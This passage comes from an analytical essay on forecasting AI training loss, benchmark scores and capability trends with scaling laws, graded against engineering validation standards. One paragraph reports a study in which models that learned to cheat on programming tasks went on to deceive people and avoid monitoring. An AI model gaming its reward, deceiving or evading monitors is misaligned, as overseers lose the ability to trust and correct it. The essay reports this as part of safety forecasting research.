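L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

L₀, the loss of a model that has learned nothing, caps the predicted loss. T is the number of examples the model is trained on, counting repeats, and D is the number of different examples. The terms of h represent the effects of too small a model, too little training, and overfitting (the harm from memorising). The overfitting term grows with model size and shrinks with more new data. With plenty of data and a single pass through it, the formula behaves much like the original.

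They tested it on four sets of their own experiments and five published sets of language-model runs, including those of Gadre and colleagues. In one test they held out the roughly 10% of runs that used the most compute, fitted each formula to the rest, and predicted the held-out losses. The original formula's typical error was about 2% on the Chinchilla runs but about 18% on their own language models, which made repeated passes through a set of simple stories. The new formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons across this test and a similar one that held out the runs with the most data. One of the two exceptions was on the same story models, so loss is still hard to forecast when data are repeated, even with a formula designed for that case.

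Sometimes loss stops falling because of the training recipe. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed and let compute grow. With standard methods, extra passes and extra parameters eventually led to overfitting. They then retuned the settings that discourage memorising. The best value for weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, was 30 times the usual one. With these settings, loss again fell as a power law as models grew. A developer who saw that the standard recipe was failing and extrapolated from it would have misjudged what a larger model could achieve with better settings.

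Microsoft avoided part of this problem with MAI-Base-2 by training the smaller models with the same degree of data repetition as the large one. The formula therefore did not have to predict the effect of repetition. This is sensible, but it only works if the developer knows in advance how much the large run will repeat its data.

### The validation grade

NASA's validation levels run roughly as follows:

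- Level 1: the conceptual model suits the problem and agrees with what people already know about it.
- Level 2: the key results compare favourably with data from a sufficiently similar system.
- Level 3: the key results compare favourably with data from the real system in a representative environment.
- Level 4: all results compare favourably with data from the real system across its full range of operation, a requirement that Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?* also describes.

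On this reading, a loss forecast for a run larger than any tested one reaches level 2 if the recipe stays the same. Theory supports the shape of the curve, and smaller models built the same way are a sufficiently similar system. Delphi's forecast for 10^23 operations was at this level when Marin registered it. That run has now finished, and Marin has compared predictions with real runs up to that scale, so a forecast for another Delphi model of that size or smaller could reach level 3.

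A forecast gets a lower grade if the training recipe changes. For example, Delphi's results provide little evidence about a model that makes many passes through its data, so a developer who hasn't done small runs with many passes should claim only level 1 for a forecast of that model's loss.

Whether a forecast for a record-sized run could ever earn level 3 depends on what counts as a representative environment. Aerospace engineers can apply wind tunnel results from small model aircraft to full-sized ones because fluid mechanics identifies the quantities that must match, such as the ratio of inertial to viscous forces, for air to flow around both in the same way. Marin's rules for adjusting the learning rate have a similar purpose. If theorists could show which features of a small training run must match those of a large one, and experiments confirmed it at several scales, a small run could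 reasonably count as representative. The theories described above are still far from that.

A developer could also cite its forecasting record. If the same recipe had produced accurate registered forecasts for ten successive 300-fold jumps in compute, an assessor might accept the next forecast at level 3. But ten such jumps would multiply compute by about 10^25, which nobody can afford. Shorter jumps are affordable, but they only support forecasts over similarly short jumps. Delphi has one registered success at 333-fold and six runs at smaller multiples, which is too little for level 3 at the next scale up.

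Level 4 is out of reach before the run, because the full range of operation includes the target itself.

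## Training experiments that test forecasts of benchmark scores

Delphi's registered forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss, but a safety team could not learn from that figure whether the model could help somebody attack a power grid. V&V 40 has a credibility factor for this problem, the relevance of the quantity of interest. An assessor compares the quantity the developer validated with the quantity the decision needs. Suppose an engineer has shown that the beam calculation predicts the sag correctly, but the decision depends on whether the bolts in the wall will hold. Sag and bolt load are related, so the result is weak evidence about the bolts, but nobody has tested a prediction of the bolt load.

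Of the three decisions rated earlier, only the choice of training settings depends on loss itself. The timing of safety tests and the safety argument before training depend on what the finished model can do. A forecaster therefore has to predict a planned run's capabilities from its compute, usually by forecasting the model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks.

### Two routes from small runs to a score

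The two-stage route goes through loss:

1. Train small models with one recipe and record the probability each gives to the correct answers on the test. The negative logarithm of that probability is the task loss.
2. Fit a scaling formula to the task losses and extend it to the planned run.
3. Take models that do better than guessing and fit an S-shaped curve that turns task loss into a score.
4. Put the predicted task loss into that curve.

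Suppose the score on a four-choice test, in per cent, is 25 + 75/(1 + e^(10(L − 1))), where L is the task loss. If the forecaster predicts a loss of 1.00 and the true value is 0.95, the forecast score is 62.5% and the real score is about 72%. At a predicted loss of 1.5, the same error would change the score by only 0.3 percentage points, because the curve is almost flat there.

The direct route leaves out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, set it out for models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters:

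1. Train small models and score them on the test.
2. Correct for guessing. On a four-choice test, 25% becomes 0 and 40% becomes 20%.
3. Fit −ln Q = A/C^α, where Q is the corrected score, C is compute, and A and α are constants for that test.
4. Calculate Q for the planned run's compute.

This simple formula also gives an S-shaped curve. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, four such increases raise a score of 0.8% to 9%, 30%, 55% and then 74%. The gains are small at first, largest in the middle and then smaller again.

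Krajewski and colleagues argue that the two-stage method compounds the errors of its two fits, and report that the direct method extrapolated better on their data. The two-stage method also needs a suitable loss for its first step, and it's not obvious which loss to use when a model has to write a program instead of choosing an answer. But the direct method only works if the small models score above chance. When they all score near zero, the two-stage method can still use the probabilities they assign to the right answers, which may be improving steadily.

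### How many tests follow a predictable curve

Both routes assume that scores follow a regular curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this for 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had given to their models. They plotted score against loss and looked for curves close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They found 18, or 39%. A reply to their paper, Robertson's *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* (2025), tabulates all six of their categories:

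| Type of curve | What happens as loss falls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | The score improves smoothly | 18 |
| Trendless | The score shows no clear direction | 9 |
| Noisy | The score improves, but erratically | 7 |
| Non-monotonic | The score changes direction | 6 |
| Inverse | The score gets worse | 4 |
| Breakthrough | The score stays flat, then rises steeply | 2 |

Sudden breakthroughs, which worry safety researchers most, were the rarest type. They may be undercounted, because a curve with no trend could be the flat part of a breakthrough that happens at a larger scale. Lourie and colleagues describe a milder case of a hidden trend. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of models because their losses covered too narrow a range, but a trend appeared in another set with a wider range.

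Robertson objects that Lourie and colleagues sorted the curves by eye and gave no numerical rule for how straight a line had to be. Robertson gave the same 46 plots to OpenAI's o3 with several sets of instructions. Given a strict definition of "predictable", o3 classified 3 tests as predictable. Given looser instructions based on the paper's wording, it classified 24 as predictable on one run and 30 on another, and a further prompt led it to classify 23 that way.

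Despite its title, the reply contains no human judgments beyond those in the original paper, so it cannot show how much people would disagree. It does show that the 39% figure is uncertain. The individual labels are more informative than the totals because 16 of the 46 tests did not count as predictable under any of the classifications. On this evidence, at least about a third of the tests in that collection are unpredictable. A forecaster who picks a test without first checking its curve takes a considerable risk.

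The other findings of Lourie and colleagues do not depend on sorting curves. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, both collections of web text, using HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage. Both groups followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the models trained on C4 seemed much better at the same loss when they measured it on programming code. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reversed which training text looked better.

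The details of a test also affect the results. On a test of common-sense questions, one research team's scores followed a clean curve, while another team's models improved and then got worse. The two teams used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. This is a problem for the third step of the two-stage route, where forecasters often combine models from several developers. A curve that converts loss into a score for those models may not apply to a new model trained on a different mix of text.

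Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that average scores across many tests tend to follow smooth curves even when scores on single tests do not. The average may be enough for a developer who wants a generally better model, but a safety team usually cares about a particular ability, and a smooth average can hide a sharp rise in one test out of fifty.

### Forecasts checked against trained models

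Krajewski and colleagues ran the largest controlled test of the direct route. They trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and scored them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. A more flexible formula, which lets the curve bend at one point, had an average error of 2.5 points.

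The error varied widely between benchmarks. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On LBPP, a programming test, it was 1.5 points, but scores were so low that this was 13% of the true value. The law was fitted only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. These are good results for a short extrapolation, but the factor of 6.7 is much smaller than the 333 in Delphi's loss forecast.

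Hu and colleagues used a neural network instead of a formula. They trained it on the histories of 144 published training runs, each scored repeatedly on 66 tests. The network predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 separate tokens. Given the first 20% of each new run, it predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

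In that comparison, Hu and colleagues gave the standard curve the true loss at every later point, so its 3.56-point error came entirely from converting loss into a score. On model families unlike those in the training data, the curve's error was about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. The network did better there too, but it needs the beginning of a run to forecast the rest, so a developer couldn't use it to decide whether a larger run is safe to start. *Universal scaling law* also extends its formula from loss to test scores over the course of training.

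#### Delphi and the problem of scores near zero

Marin used the two-stage route to forecast Delphi's scores on GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming problems). For MMLU, the first stage predicted the probability of each answer choice. For GSM8K and HumanEval, it predicted how well the model would compress a correct solution, in bits per byte of text.

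Below about 10^21 operations, Delphi's models scored close to chance on these tests, even though the underlying probabilities improved smoothly. Marin therefore had no useful scores of its own for the second stage and fitted the S-shaped curve to other developers' models. The results of Lourie and colleagues cast doubt on this step. Ruan and colleagues provide some support for it. They found that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in fact follow a smooth S-shaped curve across many published models, and that they could predict these abilities using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Marin's model card gives the error of the loss forecast but not of the three score forecasts.

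van Adrichem and colleagues found a way to get useful scores from Delphi's weak models, which is to give them hints. They tried three methods:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in front of the model.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of the words blanked out.
- Logit mixing combines the model's preferences for each next token with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution.

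Scores rose smoothly as models got more hints, and adding hints had much the same effect as adding scale. The team could therefore fit scores as a single function of compute and hint level, then use it to predict how a large model would score without hints.

On GSM8K, Delphi's models trained with less than 10^22 operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, and the largest model, trained with 10^23, scored 25.9%. Logit mixing forecast the largest model's score to within 3 points using models of up to 10^20 operations. A standard curve fitted to the same models' ordinary scores missed by 13 points, and by 12 when models of up to 10^22 operations were included. Across Delphi and four families of published models, the median error on GSM8K and two much harder tests was 21 points with the standard curve and 4.3 with logit mixing. The standard curve's worst forecast was a score near 100% for a model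 that scored 12%.

This is the best evidence so far that a forecaster can use models that can barely do a task to predict the score at a thousand times the compute. But it is much weaker than the evidence for loss. The score rose by about 24 points over that range, so an error of 3 points is about 12% of the change, compared with roughly 1% for Delphi's loss. The forecast also required repeating each small run several times. With only one random seed for most compute budgets, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

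van Adrichem and colleagues also knew the answers in advance, since every model already existed. Their main results leave out cases where even the largest model scored zero, because predicting another zero seemed trivial. For a safety forecast those cases matter, because a method that predicts a dangerous ability which never appears has raised a false alarm, and the main results cannot show how often that would happen.

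### Equal loss, unequal capability

Most of these experiments used models straight after pretraining. Developers train models further before releasing them, including by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model when it succeeds at a task. Pretraining loss does not reflect this later training.

The figures Kaplan published in December 2026 show how much difference it can make. The loss column below is pretraining loss, and the index is Anthropic's measure of overall capability, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them:

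| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the index rose by 10 points while loss fell by 0.028. At that rate, o3, whose loss was slightly lower than GPT-4o's, would have scored less than one point higher than GPT-4o. It actually scored 22 points higher, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

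According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the index from Epoch AI's public one and added many internal tests, so outsiders can't recalculate it or compare its scores directly with the public ones. But Epoch AI's index also shows faster progress from models trained to reason at length. Epoch AI puts their progress at 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The choice of tests alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between o3 and GPT-4o.

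Someone could have predicted the loss of o3's pretraining perfectly without foreseeing that o3 would be so much more capable than GPT-4o. To forecast the finished model's capability, a developer would also need to know how capability grows with the amount and kind of reinforcement learning, and to run small experiments that scale up pretraining and reinforcement learning together. The work on hinting comes closest, because four of its five model families had already been through later training. The team could not check whether all the models in each family had received the same training, so differences in training may explain some of the errors.

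#### Forecasting the best attainable score

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, account for training after pretraining by including whatever developers did. They collected scores for about 7,000 models on six tests, and the pretraining compute for each model. At each level of compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below, rather than the average. This is closer to what a safety team needs, because it approximates the best score anyone is likely to get from a given amount of pretraining.

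The researchers estimated a boundary that 98% of models should score below, given the compute used to train them. They fitted it to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, usually about three months later. On four of the six tests, the share of models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard maths problems, later models exceeded the boundary more often than intended, because better training kept raising the score models could reach with a given amount of compute. Using all the data, they estimated that the attainable score on those problems is 54% for 10^24 operations.

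This check is easier to pass than it looks. The boundary is meant to have 98% of new models below it, so if 96% fall below, the error is two percentage points, but twice as many models as intended are above it. A constant boundary that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped one. The check also covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so it tested whether the boundary holds over time but not whether it extends to larger models.

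Zhang and colleagues also found that the effect of later training depends on the test. Pretrained models were already close to the boundary on tests that mostly need knowledge, but far below it on maths and following instructions. The loss forecast is therefore a poorer guide to the multi-step work that a dangerous task is likely to require.

### Whether a score stands for the dangerous ability

Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score predicts only how a model will do on a test, while the thresholds in safety frameworks concern effects in the world, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A multiple-choice biology test measures how often the model picks the right option. Making a weapon also requires practical skills, materials and the ability to recover from mistakes, and the outcome depends partly on the abilities and limits of the person using the model.

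Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) gives three questions for checking whether a test supports a claim: what is the claim, what did the test measure, and do the two match? It distinguishes what we can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. High accuracy in arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but not the claim that it is intelligent. According to the brief, people often use even GPQA, a respected test of hard science questions, to support inflated claims about reasoning.

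The brief is mainly about companies that overstate what their models can do. In a safety argument made before training, the developer claims that the model will *not* have an ability, so the risk is understatement. A forecast that the model will fail a test easier than the real task supports that claim, because a model that fails the easier test would probably fail the real task too. A forecast of a low score on a hard or narrow test supports it much less. The model might fail such a test because of an awkward answer format and still be able to give dangerous help in conversation.

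How testers count successes can also change the result. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, first by average score and then by whether they solved each problem at least once in 50 attempts. The two rankings were almost unrelated. Large disagreements were likely because the models' average scores were all between 1.7% and 3.0%. The choice of measure still matters for safety, because someone trying to find a flaw in a bank's software can run a model hundreds of times and needs only one success.

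Success over repeated attempts can be forecast. Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to the chance of at least one correct program in a given number of tries, and its average error on held-out results for programming problems was 2.8 points. But checking whether any attempt succeeded requires an answer key or a program that recognises success. For many dangerous tasks, neither exists, or using one would itself be dangerous.

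Some risks depend on a model's behavior as well as its capabilities. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, describes a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and avoid monitoring. The reward for cheating produced these habits, so a developer could not have predicted them by extrapolating loss or programming scores.

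Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities relevant to automated AI research are now harder to measure. When the best models score close to 100%, a forecast that the next model will score 97% is probably accurate, but a safety team learns almost nothing from it.

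### The grades for benchmark forecasts

NASA's validation level 2 rests on data from a sufficiently similar system. On one reading, a benchmark forecast reaches this level if it is for a pretrained model with the same recipe as the small ones, scores on that benchmark have already followed a regular curve for that recipe, and the jump in compute is no larger than those that have worked before. Forecasts on the 12 benchmarks used by Krajewski and colleagues would largely meet these conditions for another of their models that is a few times larger.

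Delphi's score forecasts, the example of a benchmark forecast used here, get level 1. The S-shaped curve is a reasonable description of how scores improve and agrees with much of what researchers know. But when Marin made the forecasts, Delphi's own small models scored too close to chance to test the second stage, and other developers' models are not clearly similar enough to Delphi's to test it. The later success with hints on GSM8K would justify level 2 for a GSM8K forecast made with the same method, at least over a similar range.

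A forecast for a finished model after reinforcement learning also gets level 1 at best. Level 0 is fairer if the developer's calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, because results from o3 and GPT-4o have already shown that the conceptual model omits a large factor.

V&V 40 lets the assessor define the levels for the relevance of the quantity of interest. The grades below use three levels: "low" if the forecast quantity is only related to the quantity needed for the decision, "medium" if it covers part of that quantity, and "high" if the two are the same.

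| Decision | What it needs | Loss forecast | Benchmark forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training settings | The design with the lowest loss | High | Low |
| Deciding how often to test | When a model will pass a precursor test | Low | High for that same test, low for others |
| Arguing that a model will stay below a threshold | Whether it could do the harmful task | Low | Medium for a close imitation of the task, low for others |

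The best-validated forecast therefore has low relevance for both safety decisions. The benchmark forecast can be highly relevant only if the developer forecasts scores on the tests in its own safety framework. The published experiments mostly used school maths, general knowledge and short programs, which take little compute to run and have known answers.

More relevant tests would be expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, and a forecaster would need many attempts from models of several sizes. Small models would also fail almost every time. The team suggests another form of hint, replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it, but has not tried this on safety tests. It would also require a complete record of a successful attempt, which would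 be dangerous to write down for some of the abilities that matter most, such as making a pathogen.

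## The record of frontier models and forecasts beyond the tested range

V&V 40 pairs the relevance of the quantity of interest with a second factor, the relevance of the validation activities to the context of use. A developer may have tested the right quantity, but on models unlike the one the decision concerns. In the beam example, this would mean measuring the sag of steel beams when the decision is about a carbon-fibre beam.

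NASA covers this problem in its use assessment, which compares a proposed use of a model with the model's already allowed uses and its domain of validation. If the proposed use falls outside that domain, the project can reject it or allow it with restrictions. Whoever reports the result must then include an explicit warning and at least a rough idea of how much the problem could change the result.

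It is not always obvious whether a use is outside the domain. Suppose a forecaster has tested a scaling law on three models: one with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, one with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens is within the tested range for both size and data, but it lies outside the region the three points enclose because the forecaster has not tested the larger size and the larger dataset together.

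### Comparing the tested models with the target

Biomedical engineers often have to work outside the tested range, because they cannot run the decisive experiment on living patients. Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues (2017), in *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models*, proposed splitting the broad question of whether the evidence applies into narrow ones that experts can answer. Adapted to a capability forecast, the analysis runs roughly as follows:

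1. State the context of use, including the planned AI model, the quantity to forecast and the decision.
2. Describe the validation evidence: which trained models the forecaster compared with predictions, and on what quantity.
3. List every difference between the two settings, whether in the AI systems, the forecasting formula or the measurement.
4. For each difference, explain why the evidence should still count. The reason can come from theory, other experiments or expert judgment.
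5. Weigh the answers together, then accept the use, narrow it or run more tests.

The last step has no formula, so two assessors can reach different conclusions from the same list, but the list makes it hard to overlook a difference that nobody can explain away.

This section covers the third step for the three test cases. The trend forecast extends a line through METR's time horizons by a year and is used to decide how often to test for dangerous capabilities.

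| Possible difference | Loss forecast (Delphi) | Benchmark forecast (Delphi) | Trend forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 333 times the largest fitted budget | The same | Unknown |
| Architecture and settings | Same recipe | Same recipe, but the curve that gives the score comes from other developers' models | Unknown, and likely to change |
| Training text | Same recipe | Different from the text behind that curve | Unknown |
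| Training after pretraining | None | None | Unknown, with a large effect |
| Measurement | Same | Same test | The test may change |

The loss forecast differs from the tested cases in one large way, the amount of training compute, and the forecaster knows the size and direction of that difference. Researchers can test the forecast in stages by training models with 10, 30 and 100 times the original compute and checking whether the error grows. There is also some theoretical reason to expect loss to follow a smooth curve as compute increases.

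When a developer changes how it builds models, such as by adopting a new architecture or data mix, there is no comparable way to measure how far the new method is from the old one. Small experiments can also mislead, because some improvements help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new architecture makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A team that tested the architecture only at the smaller scale might discard it, and would greatly underestimate a rival that kept it.

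### How far the old trend missed

The losses OpenAI published in November are the best public record of what happens when someone extends a trend across models built in different ways. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, excluding an unreleased internal model. Loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second.

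A forecaster who extended the first line for the nine months from February to November 2026 would have predicted a fall in loss of 0.022 × 0.75, or about 0.017. Along the second line, loss fell by 0.156 × 0.75, or about 0.117, so the forecast loss would have been too high by 0.10, more than three times the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. At the first line's pace, OpenAI would have reached the November 2026 level around mid-2031.

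The error is about 600% of the predicted drop. By the same measure, the error was 1% for Delphi's largest run and 8% for the average of its seven larger runs.

These figures depend on how the analyst fits the trend lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on the fit. If the old slope stays at 0.022, that range implies a miss of 0.05 to 0.15. The faster slope is also based on only a few models.

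The measurements are open to some doubt. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, but a change that early could have distorted the earlier slope without causing a break in 2026.

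### A broken law or wrong inputs

A forecast by date combines a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from compute, data and methods, with an assumption about how much compute and data, and which methods, the developer will have by a given date. Both parts are present even if the forecaster draws only one trend line, and either could have failed in 2026.

To separate them, let C be effective compute, which is the compute of a training run multiplied by the gains in efficiency from better data and methods. A simple scaling law is then

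L = E + K/C^γ

where E is the floor and K and γ are constants. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate g, loss falls each year at a rate of

γ × (L − E) × g

If g is constant, the loss falls more slowly as it nears its floor. With steadily growing inputs, the law would therefore have predicted an even smaller drop in 2026 than the straight line did. For the fall to become seven times faster, effective compute must have grown much faster than before, or the constants must have changed.

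An invented law shows how hard it is to tell these apart from outside. With E at 0.5, K at 0.4, γ at 0.1, and C set to 1 in February 2026, the loss is 0.9. The old trend would require effective compute to grow by a factor of 1.5 in nine months, and the new one by a factor of 32. If γ were 0.05, the new trend would require a factor of about 1,000.

A factor of 32 is large but not absurd. In the example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so a factor of 32 is about 19 months of progress. If OpenAI had fallen that far behind on pretraining and then caught up, the law could have held perfectly. A factor of 1,000 would be more than three years of progress, which would be harder to explain this way.

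#### The case for a backlog

The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI fell behind and then caught up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI then had unused computing capacity and could scale up again quickly. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is long enough for another large training run, since outside estimates put such runs at three to four months.

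gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. The evidence is circumstantial, since it relies on Brockman's remark, industry reporting and a guess about which models share the same pretraining.

GPT-4.5 also fits the account. It was larger than its predecessors and had a lower loss in February 2025 than o3 did two months later. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-4.5's loss in April 2026 but did not beat it. So loss depended on what OpenAI chose to train as well as on the date.

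Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies use different text, so their losses can't be compared directly. Still, a backlog at OpenAI would explain why its trend changed more sharply, but not why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster.

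Wrong inputs therefore seem the more likely explanation. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI's models departed from a scaling law fitted to their compute, and there is a plausible account of why the inputs jumped. New evidence could change this view. If OpenAI released the compute behind each model, as Raschka would like, anyone could check whether the new models lie on the curve through the old ones. If so, that would suggest more compute, while models below the curve would suggest better data or methods, which OpenAI could confirm by training small models with the old and new recipes. The company's own forecasts from before each run would test the law most directly, because they used the planned inputs.

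#### The difficulty of forecasting the inputs

A forecaster could avoid the hidden assumption by predicting compute, data and methods separately. Compute is probably the easiest, since developers need to obtain chips and electricity in advance. Improvements in data and methods are harder to predict.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better text and better training recipes on a small scale. They took a public recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on many combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 operations, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A forecaster who counted only new architectures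 and training methods would have missed most of the gain.

Applying these figures to a frontier model would also use them outside the tested range. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer material. They also think the main benefit of better recipes may have been to make very large runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment cannot measure.

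### The break in the capabilities index

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests, accelerated at a different time from OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. It notes that both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models. The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the index's estimated acceleration, so the exact month of that estimate probably means little.

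Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. A forecast that the best score would keep rising by six points a year, the pace of models without long reasoning, would have put it at about 135 in April 2025. That month, o3 scored 147.

Since then, a straight line has worked much better. Epoch AI lists nine reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and December 2025. A least-squares line through their scores rises by about 13 points a year. Extended into 2026, it gives these forecasts for the next four record-setting models:

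| Model | Release in 2026 | Forecast | Score | 90% interval for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February | 156.2 | 156.2 | 153.7 to 159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March | 157.2 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 159.0 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 160.7 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

All four forecasts fall within Epoch AI's intervals for the scores, though the GPT-5.5 Pro forecast is only just inside. The forecasts are reconstructions rather than predictions registered in advance, and they use scores that Epoch AI has since re-estimated. Such revisions can be large. For example, Llama 3-70B has 119 points in one edition of the data and 123 in another.

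The index sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, and kept a steady pace in early 2026, when the loss began to fall quickly. A forecaster who inferred one series from the other would have been wrong both times.

#### METR's explanation

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They expected a break in the capability measures as well, because a model's loss after pretraining probably reflects some aspects of intelligence. But neither Epoch AI's index nor the METR Capability Index has a break at that time.

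They hypothesize that models differ in a second ability, how well they use additional output tokens. A model that uses a long answer well can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Improving this ability can raise test scores while the pretraining loss hardly changes. Neither index limits how much a model writes, so both reflect the two abilities together, and the balance between them has shifted over OpenAI's successive models.

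This would explain both breaks. In 2024 and 2025, reasoning models learned to use more tokens, so the index rose while the loss stayed nearly flat. In 2026, pretraining improved faster. For the index to stay on its line, gains from using more tokens must have slowed at about the same time, or scores must not yet fully reflect the better pretraining. The note is an early research update with less review than METR's reports, and a hypothesis with two adjustable causes can fit many patterns. Someone could test this hypothesis by limiting every model to the same number of output tokens and checking whether the 2026 break appears in the scores.

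Epoch AI's April report contains a weak hint in its favour. The one measure that did not accelerate with reasoning models was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed an acceleration.

#### One frontier, several developers

A line through the best models also mixes companies that improve at different times. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that only OpenAI's models had the 2024 break. Anthropic's models had a similar break, roughly a doubling of pace, only in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, rather than the whole frontier speeding up twice. Each speedup may have come when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and whichever company was ahead determined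 the overall trend.

The later data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges. But if the argument is right, a forecast for a developer's next model should start from that developer's own record. Which company a safety team works for would also matter, because a steady overall trend could hide a sudden acceleration at a company that was catching up.

### The validation grade for trend forecasts

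Level 1 for validation depends on the conceptual model, which for a trend forecast is the assumption that the combined effect of investment, data and new methods will keep its recent pace. This assumption is reasonable over a few months, because developers have already ordered the chips and started many of the training runs, but it has failed repeatedly over a year or more. The trends in the index and the time horizon both sped up in 2024, and the trend in OpenAI's loss sped up in 2026.

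In the most careful test of such forecasts, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It scored their predictions of later results, then added one more data point and repeated the process. Its main measure was the error in predictions up to six months ahead. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on three of the four series. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

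The winning choice depends on knowing that reasoning models are a separate group, which a forecaster could not have known in early 2024. Forecasters today likewise do not know what the next such group will be. Those three series also consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other tasks may not have accelerated as much.

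On this evidence, a trend forecast gets level 1 for up to six months and level 0 beyond that. The four forecasts from the index line nearly reach level 2, but they count as only one success on one measure, and the same method failed to predict loss over the same months.

### Grades for use and inputs

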